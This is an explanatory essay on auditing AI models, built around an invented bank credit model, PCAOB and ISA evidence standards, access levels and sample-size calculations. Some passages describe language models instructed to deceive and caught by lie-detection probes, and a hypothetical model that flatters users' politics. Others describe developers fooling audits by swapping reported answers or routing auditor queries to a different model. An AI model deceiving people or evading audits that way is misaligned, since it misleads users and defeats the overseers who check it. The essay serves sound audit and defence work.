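# How auditors test the way an AI model produces its outcomes

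## What the auditor must show and what counts as evidence

An audit of an AI model is an independent examination of whether the model works as its owner says it does. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines audits of every kind as systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluations, usually against existing standards or regulations. For AI, *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a recent MIT Press book's definition of an audit as a rigorous evaluation of the "core claims, expectations, or standards pertaining to an AI system". Auditors have to work from claims when they cannot inspect the system itself. This is often the case because banks and public bodies buy many of their models from outside suppliers, who may keep the code private.

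### What a model is, and how much of it an auditor sees

A model, in this setting, is a procedure that turns data into an estimate. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), US banking regulators define it more fully as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to process input data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

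A credit model's input might be an applicant's income, existing debts and years in the current job. Its output is a probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay), or a decision to approve or decline based on that probability. Its internals are the code, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the inputs combine), the intermediate computations and the training data.

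An auditor who can see all of a model's weights might still be unable to say why one applicant got a loan and another did not. People write the rules of a traditional algorithm, and an auditor can usually read them, but a machine-learning model derives its rules from data. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits central government, observes that much of the progress in machine learning has come from models whose rules are difficult to understand or interrogate.

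Most auditors do not get that far. Diakopoulos names intellectual property, security and privacy as the interests that weigh against access. A vendor that sells the same model to several banks has reason to guard its code, and the training data may include the financial histories of people who never agreed to share them with an auditor. In finance, regulated audit authorities have mandated access to information, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* finds no equivalent bodies for AI. An AI auditor's access therefore depends largely on what the contract allows and the vendor will tolerate. The lowest useful level is query access, which lets the auditor only send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

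### From a vague question to claims that a test could refute

An auditor needs statements about a model that some observation could contradict. The question "How does the model produce its outcomes?" is a poor basis for an audit because a vendor can answer with a diagram of the system or a few pages on how its developers trained it, and it would be hard to name a test result that proved the answer wrong.

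Financial auditors solved a version of this problem long ago. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, treats a company's accounts as a set of assertions that management makes, explicitly or implicitly. A company that reports $5 million of inventory is asserting that the goods exist, that it has rights to them, that it has left nothing out and that $5 million is an appropriate value. Auditors test each assertion separately because any one of them can be false while the others are true.

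The same can be done for a model. The lender example is an invented case. A bank buys a credit model from a vendor and uses it to approve or decline loan applications. The auditor has query access to the model and a log of 40,000 past decisions with the inputs that went into them, but no access to the internals. The vendor makes three claims:

1. The log claim: the logged decisions are what the approved version of the model gives on the logged inputs.
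2. The prediction claim: the model predicts default better than a simple alternative.
3. The postcode claim: postcode has no material effect on decisions.

The auditor tests the log claim by sending a logged application to the approved version and comparing the result with the one in the log. Scores can differ in the last few decimal places for harmless reasons, so the auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. The claim fails if the results differ by more than that.

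To test the prediction claim, the auditor needs a measure of "better", a named simple alternative, and loans old enough for the bank to know who defaulted. The postcode claim needs a definition of "material". Suppose that changing only the postcode reverses three decisions in every thousand. The vendor may consider that negligible, while the three applicants may disagree. The auditor must set the threshold before looking at the results, since a threshold chosen afterwards can make almost any result pass. The meaning of "effect" also matters. A model could ignore the postcode field entirely and still treat two neighbourhoods differently, because other inputs, such as the value of the applicant's home, tend to vary with the neighbourhood. The vendor's claim covers only the postcode field, so confirming it does not rule out such differences.

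Some concerns cannot be turned into claims of this kind. Diakopoulos cites the researcher Abeba Birhane and her colleagues, who say that certain societal effects of AI are not suited to auditing, and adds that some become visible only over a long period. For example, an auditor cannot tell from 40,000 logged decisions whether the bank's lending gradually changes who can afford to live in a district. Even if all three of the vendor's claims hold, they do not establish that the model is lawful or fair.

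Stating the claims also settles who has to produce which evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a sequence for audits against fixed criteria. The audited party submits documents, and the auditor forms an initial opinion on whether those documents, taken as true, meet the criteria. The auditor then checks whether they are true before reaching a final opinion, for instance by having the audited party show the computation behind a reported bias test. In the lender example, a validation report from the vendor with a good accuracy figure would be enough for the initial opinion on the prediction claim. Lack of access to the model's internals becomes a problem at the second step, because if the vendor will not show the computation, the auditor has to check the figure another way.

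### Seven procedures for getting evidence

The PCAOB defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion, whether it supports or contradicts management's assertions. The PCAOB lists seven specific procedures for obtaining this evidence. It wrote them for company accounts, so they apply to AI models only by analogy, but most need little adaptation.

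| Procedure | What the auditor does | An instance in the lender example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records, documents or a physical asset | Reads the bank's approval record for the model and notes the version number and date |
| Observation | Watches other people carry out a process | Watches bank staff install a new version of the model |
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people inside or outside the company | Asks the vendor's engineers whether postcode is among the inputs |
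| Confirmation | Obtains a written reply directly from another party | Writes to a credit bureau, which replies with the data it supplied on certain applicants |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Works out the accuracy figure in the vendor's report again from the scores and repayment records behind it |
| Reperformance | Independently carries out a procedure that company staff originally performed | Sends logged inputs to the model again and compares the results with the log |
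| Analytical procedures | Studies whether figures stand in a plausible relationship to each other | Sets monthly approval rates beside applicants' incomes and looks into a month in which approvals jumped and incomes did not |

Under PCAOB standards, inquiry of company personnel does not by itself provide sufficient evidence for a relevant assertion or support a conclusion that a control works. Auditors may be tempted to rely on inquiry in an AI audit because the vendor's engineers know far more about the model than anyone else they will meet. But if an engineer says the model does not use postcode, the auditor still has to test that claim.

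Observation provides evidence only about the period when the auditor is watching, and people may work differently when they know someone is watching. Similarly, a vendor that can recognise the auditor's queries could send them to a different version of the model from the one that serves the bank's customers.

The log claim depends on reperformance, which is the procedure that fits the analogy least well. The PCAOB describes the original work as that of company personnel, and an accountant who redoes a clerk's reconciliation applies their own judgment to it. When an auditor resubmits a loan application to the model, the same model does the same work again. Only the choice of inputs, the sending and the comparison are independent. A match therefore supports the statement that this model gives this answer on this input, but doesn't show whether the answer was good.

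Under AS 1105, an action's purpose determines what kind of procedure it is, so the same action can count as different kinds. A test of controls examines whether a safeguard works, while a substantive procedure looks for errors in the figures themselves. To check the log claim, an auditor might test whether the bank's release process could have let an unapproved version go live unnoticed, or rerun the logged applications and look for mismatches. An auditor who does both learns more from a mismatch, because the release records may show when it began.

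The PCAOB also distinguishes between testing everything, testing specific items, and testing a sample. Testing everything suits procedures that the auditor can automate effectively, which may include rerunning a log if the vendor permits 40,000 queries. Testing specific items, such as every declined applicant with a high income, is a good way to find problems. But the auditor cannot project the results to the rest of the log, because those items were chosen for being unusual.

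### Enough evidence, of the right kind

AS 1105 requires the auditor to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk of a material error rises, and less further corroboration as the quality of the evidence already obtained improves. Appropriateness refers to the quality of the evidence, which must be both relevant and reliable.

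Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim. The PCAOB says it depends on the design of the procedure, its timing and the level of detail of the information. In the lender example, if the vendor updated the model in June, queries run in September provide little evidence about decisions from March. Similarly, an overall approval rate, however exact, has no bearing on the postcode claim until the auditor breaks it down by postcode.

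The design of a test includes its direction. An auditor who starts from the log and reruns its entries can find wrong entries, but not decisions missing from the log. To find those, the auditor has to start from another record, perhaps the bank's file of refusal letters, and check that every letter has an entry in the log.

The PCAOB gives general rules for judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. A company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information are effective.

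Query results are direct evidence, since the auditor sends the input and reads the output. They are strong evidence of what the vendor's interface returned that day, but much weaker evidence of which model version was behind it, because the auditor relies on the vendor for that information. The log needs separate testing because the company produced it. The PCAOB expects the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information, or the controls over them, and to judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

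Vendor documents that reach the auditor through the bank fall under paragraph .10A of AS 1105, which covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received and kept it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that would have prevented changes. By analogy, if the bank hands over the vendor's validation report, the auditor would want to know whether it is the report the vendor sent.

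An auditor needs less evidence when the evidence is better, but the PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality. Suppose that someone at the bank, knowing that an audit was coming, had run all 40,000 applications through the current model and overwritten the old decisions in the log with the new ones. The auditor's rerun would match the log perfectly, but even 40,000 matches would be little evidence of what the bank had told its customers. One refusal letter from the time, for an application that the log shows as approved, would be better evidence of that than all the matches together.

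Such a letter would also create a conflict. When evidence from two sources conflicts, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do the further work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. This could easily happen with the postcode claim. The engineers say that postcode is not an input, but when the auditor runs a paired test with two applications that differ only in postcode, the scores differ. The engineers may be mistaken, or the bank's own software may do something with the postcode before the model receives the application. The auditor cannot average the two findings or choose the one with more documentation.

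### The proposed revision of ISA 500

Many auditors outside the United States follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which cover evidence in ISA 500. On 5 August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026), which issues the ISAs, proposed revising ISA 500, along with ISA 330 on responding to risk and ISA 520 on analytical procedures.

Under the proposal, information would count as audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, as the Australian standard-setter explains in AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The idea goes back to an earlier draft, the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2022), which described information as the input and audit evidence as the output. The PCAOB's definition is looser because it includes information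 from audit procedures "or other sources". Under the stricter definition, neither the bank's log of 40,000 decisions nor the vendor's report is evidence until the auditor has applied procedures to it. This seems the better starting point for AI audits, because so much of the material comes from the party that made the claims.

Auditors would also have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now need only consider. The draft names five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. In the lender example, the log might count as accurate if the income it records for an applicant matches the application, complete if no decisions are missing, and authentic if it is the record the system made at the time, which the overwritten log would not be. Bias may be more of a concern in the vendor's validation report, because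 its figures may come from a set of loans on which the model happened to do well. A credit bureau with no stake in the sale would be a more credible source than the vendor's sales staff.

The AUASB stresses that the list is "not a checklist". The auditor judges which attributes matter for the particular procedure, and need not consider the authenticity of every record. For the log claim, authenticity and completeness matter most. For the prediction claim, the auditor would be more concerned with whether the repayment records are accurate and how the loans were chosen. Under a new requirement, the auditor would also have to obtain evidence about the information's reliability, by testing the controls that protect it or by other procedures. The companion draft of ISA 330 adds that auditors must not favour corroborating evidence or leave out contradictory evidence.

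The proposal contains little about auditing AI models. The IAASB chose principles over rules for particular technologies, and the new appendix on technology covers the tools that auditors use. The board unanimously approved the proposal as a draft in June 2026, and comments are due by 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). In a work plan updated in March 2026, the IAASB (2026) aims for final standards in the fourth quarter of 2027. The board wants at least 18 months between approval and first use, so auditors would not have to apply the new text before about the second quarter of 2029.

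### Where audits of models come from

Most of the methods come from two older practices, neither of which grew out of financial-statement auditing. The first is public audit. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a white paper on auditing governments' machine-learning systems on 24 November 2020, the date given in AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). In *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, calls it the first internationally agreed paper of its kind and says that the five offices drew on pilot audits of AI and their experience with ordinary software projects. The core of the white paper is an audit catalogue of questions and suggested tests for auditors to work through.

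The paper's auditor has much more access to the model than the one in the lender example. Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian office's innovation lab, summarises the paper in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. He hopes to find a well-commented codebase and extensive records of the hardware and software, so that an auditor can test whether the work is reproducible. He also suggests training and testing the chosen model against other models. An outsider can do part of this by building a rival model, but cannot retrain the vendor's. The National Audit Office, writing about the same paper, noted that public bodies often lack the staff to build such systems, depend on commercial suppliers, and may take on a model without understanding how to maintain it.

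The other practice is model validation in banks, where the vendor problem is familiar. US supervisors set out their expectations in a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The two main components of validation under the new guidance are a review of conceptual soundness, which examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and outcomes analysis, which compares its outputs with what happened. Monitoring continues while the model is in use.

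A bank that buys a model may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for a model it built itself. The agencies acknowledge this but say the principles still apply. They say sound practice includes having the bank or an outside party validate the vendor's product, understanding its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and continuing to check its outputs against outcomes. They do not explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor has withheld.

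The Federal Reserve and the other agencies give part of an answer in their general discussion of validation. They write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Interpretability measures show which inputs drive a model's outputs, and an outsider can calculate some of them from queries alone. Benchmarking requires only the outputs and something to compare them with. This helps an auditor in a position like the one in the lender example, because it gives two kinds of outside test a recognised place in validation. The agencies are commenting on practicality, though, and do not say that either test proves as much as examining the theory would. They also do not link the remark to vendor models.

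The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An auditor can therefore use SR 26-2 as a description of good practice, but cannot treat a departure from it as a rule violation.

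A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The reason given is that both are new and rapidly evolving. The guidance still covers other AI models, including conventional credit models like the vendor's. If the bank added a language model to write its refusal letters, that part of the system would fall outside the guidance, and the agencies would leave the bank to choose suitable controls through its general risk management.

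## How much access and how many test cases an auditor needs

An auditor who knows which claims to test still has to agree with the vendor on how much of the model the auditor can inspect and how many queries the auditor can run. Running many queries makes up for not being able to inspect the model for some claims, but not for others. An auditor who finds this out late may have spent the whole budget on tests that the model could not have failed.

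### Levels of access

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model's internals an auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box (query) access from grey-box access to some of the internals and white-box access to all of them. It adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model. The table divides these levels more finely and starts with the log, which is all an auditor has if the vendor allows no queries.

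| Level | What the auditor receives | What this newly allows | An instance in the lender example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Past inputs and decisions | Measuring past results | Compares approval rates between postcodes |
| Queries | The output for any input the auditor chooses | Rerunning old cases and trying invented ones | Sends one application twice with different postcodes |
| Queries with probabilities | The score behind each decision | Seeing effects too small to change a decision | Sees the default probability rise from 11% to 13% while the decision stays "approve" |
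| Some hidden layers | Intermediate numbers the model computes for each case | Checking whether a reported answer fits the input | Looks for traces of postcode in a model that supposedly ignores it |
| Full weights | All the numbers that training adjusted | Calculating which changes to an input would move the output most | Searches directly for applicants whose decision hangs on a trivial detail |
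| Documents and staff | Code, training data, design records, internal test results, engineers' answers | Tracing a fault to its cause | Learns that the training data held few rural loans |

Only neural networks have hidden layers. A neural network processes an input in stages, called layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The hidden layers are those between the input and the output. If the vendor's product is a simple scoring formula, it has no hidden layers for the auditor to examine.

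With full weights, an auditor can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Gradients help the auditor decide where to look for failures, which an auditor with only queries has to find by trial and error. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Auditors of language models do this to check whether abilities that the developer tried to remove are still there.

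Documents and staff are the last level in the table, but an auditor can have access to them without any of the other levels. A vendor may well hand over design records but refuse access to the model. The reverse also happens, and an auditor who had all the model's weights but no documents would still not know which loans the developer trained it on.

### Whether query access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their most general argument is that no finite number of queries can rule out a failure on an untested input unless the auditor makes further assumptions. A credit model with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, could receive 10<sup>20</sup> different applications. Auditors have to guess which of them matter, and their guesses affect the result. Ordinary test sets tend to miss failures that occur only on unusual inputs,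 including failures that somebody planted deliberately.

Queries also test the whole system, not just the model. If the bank's software alters an application before the model receives it, or overrides some of the model's decisions afterwards, the auditor sees only the combined effect. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the fault. Casper and colleagues add that explanations computed from queries alone can misidentify what caused a decision.

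They illustrate the advantage of examining a model's internals with a language model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor could try many conversations, find no flattery, and still know little about the conversations left untried. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal numbers whether a user had sounded conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. The same reasoning would apply to postcode, but the test would probably be inconclusive here, because a classifier could partly recover the postcode from home values even if the model never received it. Failure to recover it might also mean only that the auditor's classifier was weak.

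Most of their evidence comes from image and language models, and much of it concerns people trying to make a model fail. This evidence is strongest against claims that a model never does something. A claim that something happens in fewer than 1% of a bank's applications is easier to test from outside, because the auditor needs to know only about the applications the bank receives.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should get at least query access. It exposes no code or training data, the same test works on models built in different ways, and it costs less than deeper inspection, so auditors can repeat it often. They also point out that an output definitely shows the system's own behaviour, while other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence. For example, a design document may describe a model that the vendor never shipped.

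Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about the developer's intentions or working practices, and may not give an injured person what they need to seek redress. They argue that auditors often need more than queries, such as access to probabilities, but seldom need access to the entire process by which the developer built the model. To decide how much more, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, decides how often a wrong verdict is tolerable, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption at that error rate. The presumption determines who carries the burden of proof. For example, if the auditor presumes that at least 1% of the log is wrong, the vendor loses unless the evidence shows otherwise.

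Vendors' main objection to giving auditors access to a model is the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work on site under confidentiality terms like those in financial audits. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors examine nuclear facilities in person.

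### What more access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the value of access on three audit tasks. For each task they trained a probe, a small neural network that acts as the auditor and reaches a verdict using the information available at a given level of access. They varied the access, the amount of data (the number of queries or transcripts) and the compute (measured by the size of the probe), and ran every combination 64 times.

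The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps and allowed the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. Access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap is calculated from outputs, which an auditor with queries already has.

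The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer reports the model's response to a different input, one that gets the opposite decision with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.50 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect. With access to only the decision, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had, because a decision such as "approved" could belong to almost any application. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data improved the probe's score little.

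The developer in this experiment swapped the input but passed on the real hidden-layer values for the swapped case. The team did not test a developer who also invented those values. Their probe also evaluated each response on its own, while a human auditor could compare it with the log or with answers to similar applications.

For the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four language models, some of which had been instructed to deceive. The largest had 72 billion weights. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts with no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to a single hidden layer scored 0.92. Using 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer raised the score to 0.98. The need for access depended on the model, since a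 probe given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe had been trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

These figures come from laboratory experiments. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs each, and the researchers knew the right answer for every training case, which an auditor of a bank would not. The contrast between those two tasks still applies to the lender example. The vendor's three claims, like the fairness gap, are about outputs, so an auditor can test them with query access alone if the answers are genuine. Checking whether the answers are genuine is the second task, and examining more decisions does not help with it.

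The EU's AI Act treats access to the model as a last resort. Some high-risk systems must be assessed before they go on the market by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. Annex VII, as published on the European Commission's AI Act site, lets the body demand further evidence or tests from the provider, and requires it to run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. The body can access the trained model and its parameters only if it makes a reasoned request, the assessment requires access, and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Access is also subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets, according to the full text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

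The assessor must therefore explain what queries and documents could not settle. The results of Goyal and colleagues would support a request based on suspected answer swapping better than one based on a gap between groups. The auditor in the lender example is not a notified body, so any such right would have to come from the bank's contract with the vendor.

### How many cases a clean result needs

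Suppose the auditor draws n decisions at random from the log, reruns them and finds no mismatch. If a share p of the log were wrong, each draw would match with probability 1 − p, and all n would match with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this probability must be at most 0.05:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Mismatch rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no mismatch | The same rate in a log of 40,000 |
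|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,000 decisions |
| 1% | 299 | 400 decisions |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 40 decisions |

The number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by p. The 95% means that if the mismatch rate were 1% or more, a sample of 299 would contain no mismatches at most one time in twenty. Even after 299 matches, the log could still contain nearly 400 wrong decisions, as the last column shows. The size of the log hardly affects the number of cases needed, unless the sample is a large part of the log.

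A single mismatch changes the result considerably. The auditor now needs the rate at which one mismatch or none would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>299</sup> + 299p(1 − p)<sup>298</sup> = 0.05

The solution is about 1.6%, or roughly 630 decisions in the log. An auditor who wants to allow for one mismatch and rule out a mismatch rate of 1% needs 473 test cases.

The auditor has to choose between these plans at the start. Testing 299 cases and, if one fails, accepting the log after another 174 clean cases makes it more likely that a bad log will be accepted. A log with a mismatch rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%, because it has two chances to pass. Whatever the plan, the auditor also has to find out why a case failed, since the same fault may affect every application of a certain kind.

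### Why the auditor must draw the sample

The formula applies only when every decision in the log has the same chance of selection, so it doesn't work for hand-picked cases. If an auditor picks 299 applications that came close to the approval threshold and finds 12 mismatches, those 12 are a serious finding. They don't show that 4% of the log is wrong, because small numerical differences are most likely to flip a decision near the threshold. Finding no mismatches in hand-picked cases doesn't establish an error rate for the whole log either.

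If the vendor picks the cases, a clean result may mean nothing, since a vendor who knows where the 400 wrong decisions are can avoid them. This can also happen without dishonesty. Bank staff asked for 299 applications may export the most recent ones, all decided by the current version of the model, and so leave out any errors that earlier versions made.

The auditor should therefore first obtain the complete log, number its entries and select from them with a random number generator, recording the settings so that someone else can repeat the draw. The vendor should not learn the selection before the queries arrive. The auditor should also draw individual decisions rather than whole days. Ten randomly chosen days with 30 decisions each also make 300 cases, but they may easily miss errors that all date from one week.

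### Why comparing groups takes more cases

A zero-mismatch test is cheap because one failure is enough to upset it. Comparing two groups is harder, since both rates are usually far from zero and each comes with its own sampling error. Suppose the auditor sends the model logged applications from two districts to compare their approval rates, and both rates are near 50%. With n applications from each district, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

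1.96 × √(0.5/n)

An auditor needs 769 applications per district for a margin of error of five percentage points, and 19,208 for a margin of one point. With 769, the audit would still miss a real five-point difference about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the auditor needs about 1,570 per district.

The number of test cases needed to estimate a rate grows with the square of the precision, while the number needed for a clean result grows only in proportion to it. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) prove in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that when the rate is well away from 0% and 100%, no procedure that uses fresh random cases can avoid the squared growth, even if the model's owner helps. Proportional growth is possible only when the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

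Small groups increase the required sample further. If one district accounts for 2% of applications, a random sample would need about 38,450 of the log's 40,000 entries to include 769 from that district. The auditor can instead sample each district separately, but would still have to test nearly all of the small district's roughly 800 applications. A reliable comparison of future applicants would need 1,570 applications from that district, more than the log contains.

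### Choosing queries as the answers come in

An auditor can sometimes use fewer queries by choosing each one based on the answers so far. Suppose a model approves everyone above a certain income, and there are 1,000 possible income levels. Testing every level takes 1,000 queries, but starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time finds the threshold in ten. The auditor can then calculate each group's approval rate from the applicants' incomes without more queries. This works only if the auditor is right to assume that the model has a single income threshold.

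In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) apply the idea to the largest gap in average outcome between any two of several groups. If an auditor estimates each group's average directly, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many queries per group. Their method, ALeBi, starts with a set of candidate rules for how the model treats members of different groups relative to each other. The auditor draws one applicant from each group at random and queries the model only if the remaining candidates disagree about how its decisions on those applicants will compare. The auditor then discards every candidate that was wrong. Any candidate left at the end can be used to estimate the gap.

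Because the applicants are still drawn at random, the result applies to the whole population, which it would not if the auditor had gone looking for suspicious cases. However, the guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidate rules, and the saving is possible only if a limited number of queries can tell those rules apart.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on records from criminal justice, German consumer credit and schools. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally well below that of direct estimation. A rival method that reconstructs the whole model could reach almost zero error, but only when the right model was among its candidates. Each query covers one applicant from every group, so 1,000 queries on the credit data, which had four groups, involve 4,000 applicants. The method would therefore have a smaller advantage for an auditor whose contract counts each application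 separately.

Another experiment involved an owner who falsifies answers once the auditor's estimate begins to show a disparity. The auditor responds by asking about several similar sets of applicants and taking the most common answer. On one model of the criminal-justice data, with a 40% chance of falsification, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The defence assumes that the owner falsifies fewer than half the answers and that the model treats similar applicants alike. It would fail against an owner who lies consistently, because the most common answer would be false.

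### Letting the owner do most of the work

The other way to reduce the auditor's work is to have the vendor run most of the test cases and prove that it did so honestly. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, in which a weaker party checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted one by asking it questions it could not have predicted. Couteau and colleagues adapt the idea to claims about a model's average behaviour.

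Suppose the vendor claims that the model's default predictions are wrong for 10% of loans. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true error rate is within one percentage point of 10%, and to reject it if the rate is more than six points away. Between those limits, either verdict is acceptable.

1. The vendor fixes the model and the claim, and both sides agree on what counts as an error.
2. The auditor draws 11,805 loans at random from those whose outcome is known, and sends them to the vendor with their repayment records.
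3. The vendor runs the model on all of them and reports, loan by loan, whether it was right.
4. The auditor works out the error rate from the vendor's report, and rejects the claim if this differs from 10% by more than 3.5 points.
5. Only now does the auditor choose 239 of the loans at random, query the model on each, and compare the results with the report. A single discrepancy is enough to reject the claim.

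The protocol works because a vendor making a false claim must falsify enough answers that random checks will probably find one. If the true error rate is more than six points from 10%, the rate in a sample of this size will almost certainly be more than 4.75 points away. To bring the reported rate within 3.5 points, the vendor must falsify more than 1.25% of the answers. By the same formula as for a clean log, 239 random checks would miss every falsified answer less than 5% of the time. The sample may be unrepresentative in another 5% of cases, so a false claim passes at most 10% of the time. An auditor working alone would need about 2,400 queries for the same limit on error, using the same method of bounding it.

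The figure of 11,805 comes from Couteau and colleagues' sample-size formula, 8 ln(2/δ)/g², where δ is the 5% chance of an unrepresentative sample and g is the five-point distance between the two limits. The auditor still has to collect all those loans, but the protocol reduces the number of queries. This helps if the vendor caps queries at 300, and even more if a person has to read and judge each output.

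An honest vendor and an honest auditor may disagree about whether a refusal letter is misleading. For such cases, Couteau and colleagues give a version in which the vendor reports only a total. The vendor then divides the total between two halves of the sample, committing to both figures before the auditor picks a half. They repeat this until one case is left for the auditor to judge. The auditor runs the whole procedure many times and accepts a certain number of disagreements. This works as long as g is more than twice the average disagreement between the vendor and the auditor.

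If the cases come from a public computer program that generates artificial applications, the auditor doesn't have to collect a sample. The parties can let a future lottery draw determine which applications the program produces. The vendor evaluates them once, and any number of auditors can check the results with a few queries each. But the results hold only for artificial applicants. Couteau and colleagues calculate how far off they could be for real applicants, and the possible error is large for small groups. If the artificial and real populations differ by one percentage point in total, a rate for a group that makes up 5% of the artificial applicants could be off by as much as 50 points.

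The guarantee holds even against a vendor with unlimited computing power who knows everything about the model and the data, unless the vendor can change the model after seeing the sample or learns which 239 loans the auditor will check before the vendor has reported on all of them. Any update to the model requires a new proof. The guarantee also depends on the model answering the auditor's queries being the one the claim is about, which the auditor has to establish separately.

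## Running the model's work again

An auditor can repeat the work behind a model's decisions in three ways. Replay means sending logged inputs to the model again and comparing the new outputs with the logged ones. Recalculation means redoing the steps around the model, such as preparing the inputs, applying the approval threshold and calculating the figures in a performance report. Rebuilding means building a new copy of the model from its documentation and checking whether it behaves like the original.

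| | What goes in | What the auditor does | What a match proves | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Logged inputs and query access to the approved version | Sends the inputs and compares the outputs with the log | This version gives the logged answers on these inputs | Wrong inputs, a different version, an altered log or random variation |
| Recalculation | Raw records, the written rule for the step and the model's scores | Redoes the step with separate software | The bank or vendor followed the written rule on these cases | A coding error, an unwritten rule or the auditor's own mistake |
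| Rebuilding | Design documents, plus training data if the auditor has to train the copy | Writes the model again and runs it on the same cases | The documents describe the model well enough to reproduce these outputs | Incomplete documents, chance differences in training or the auditor's own mistake |

A perfect replay is evidence that a model runs consistently, but the model's logic can still be wrong. Suppose the vendor's developers mistook monthly income for annual income, so that the model treats an applicant who earns $4,000 a month as earning $4,000 a year. The model would decline her in March and again in November, and a replay would match the log on all 40,000 decisions. An auditor who recalculated the inputs from the application forms might find the error if the bank had a written rule for income. Rebuilding the model from its documentation would expose the error only if the documentation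 gave the correct rule, because the auditor's copy would repeat any mistake written there.

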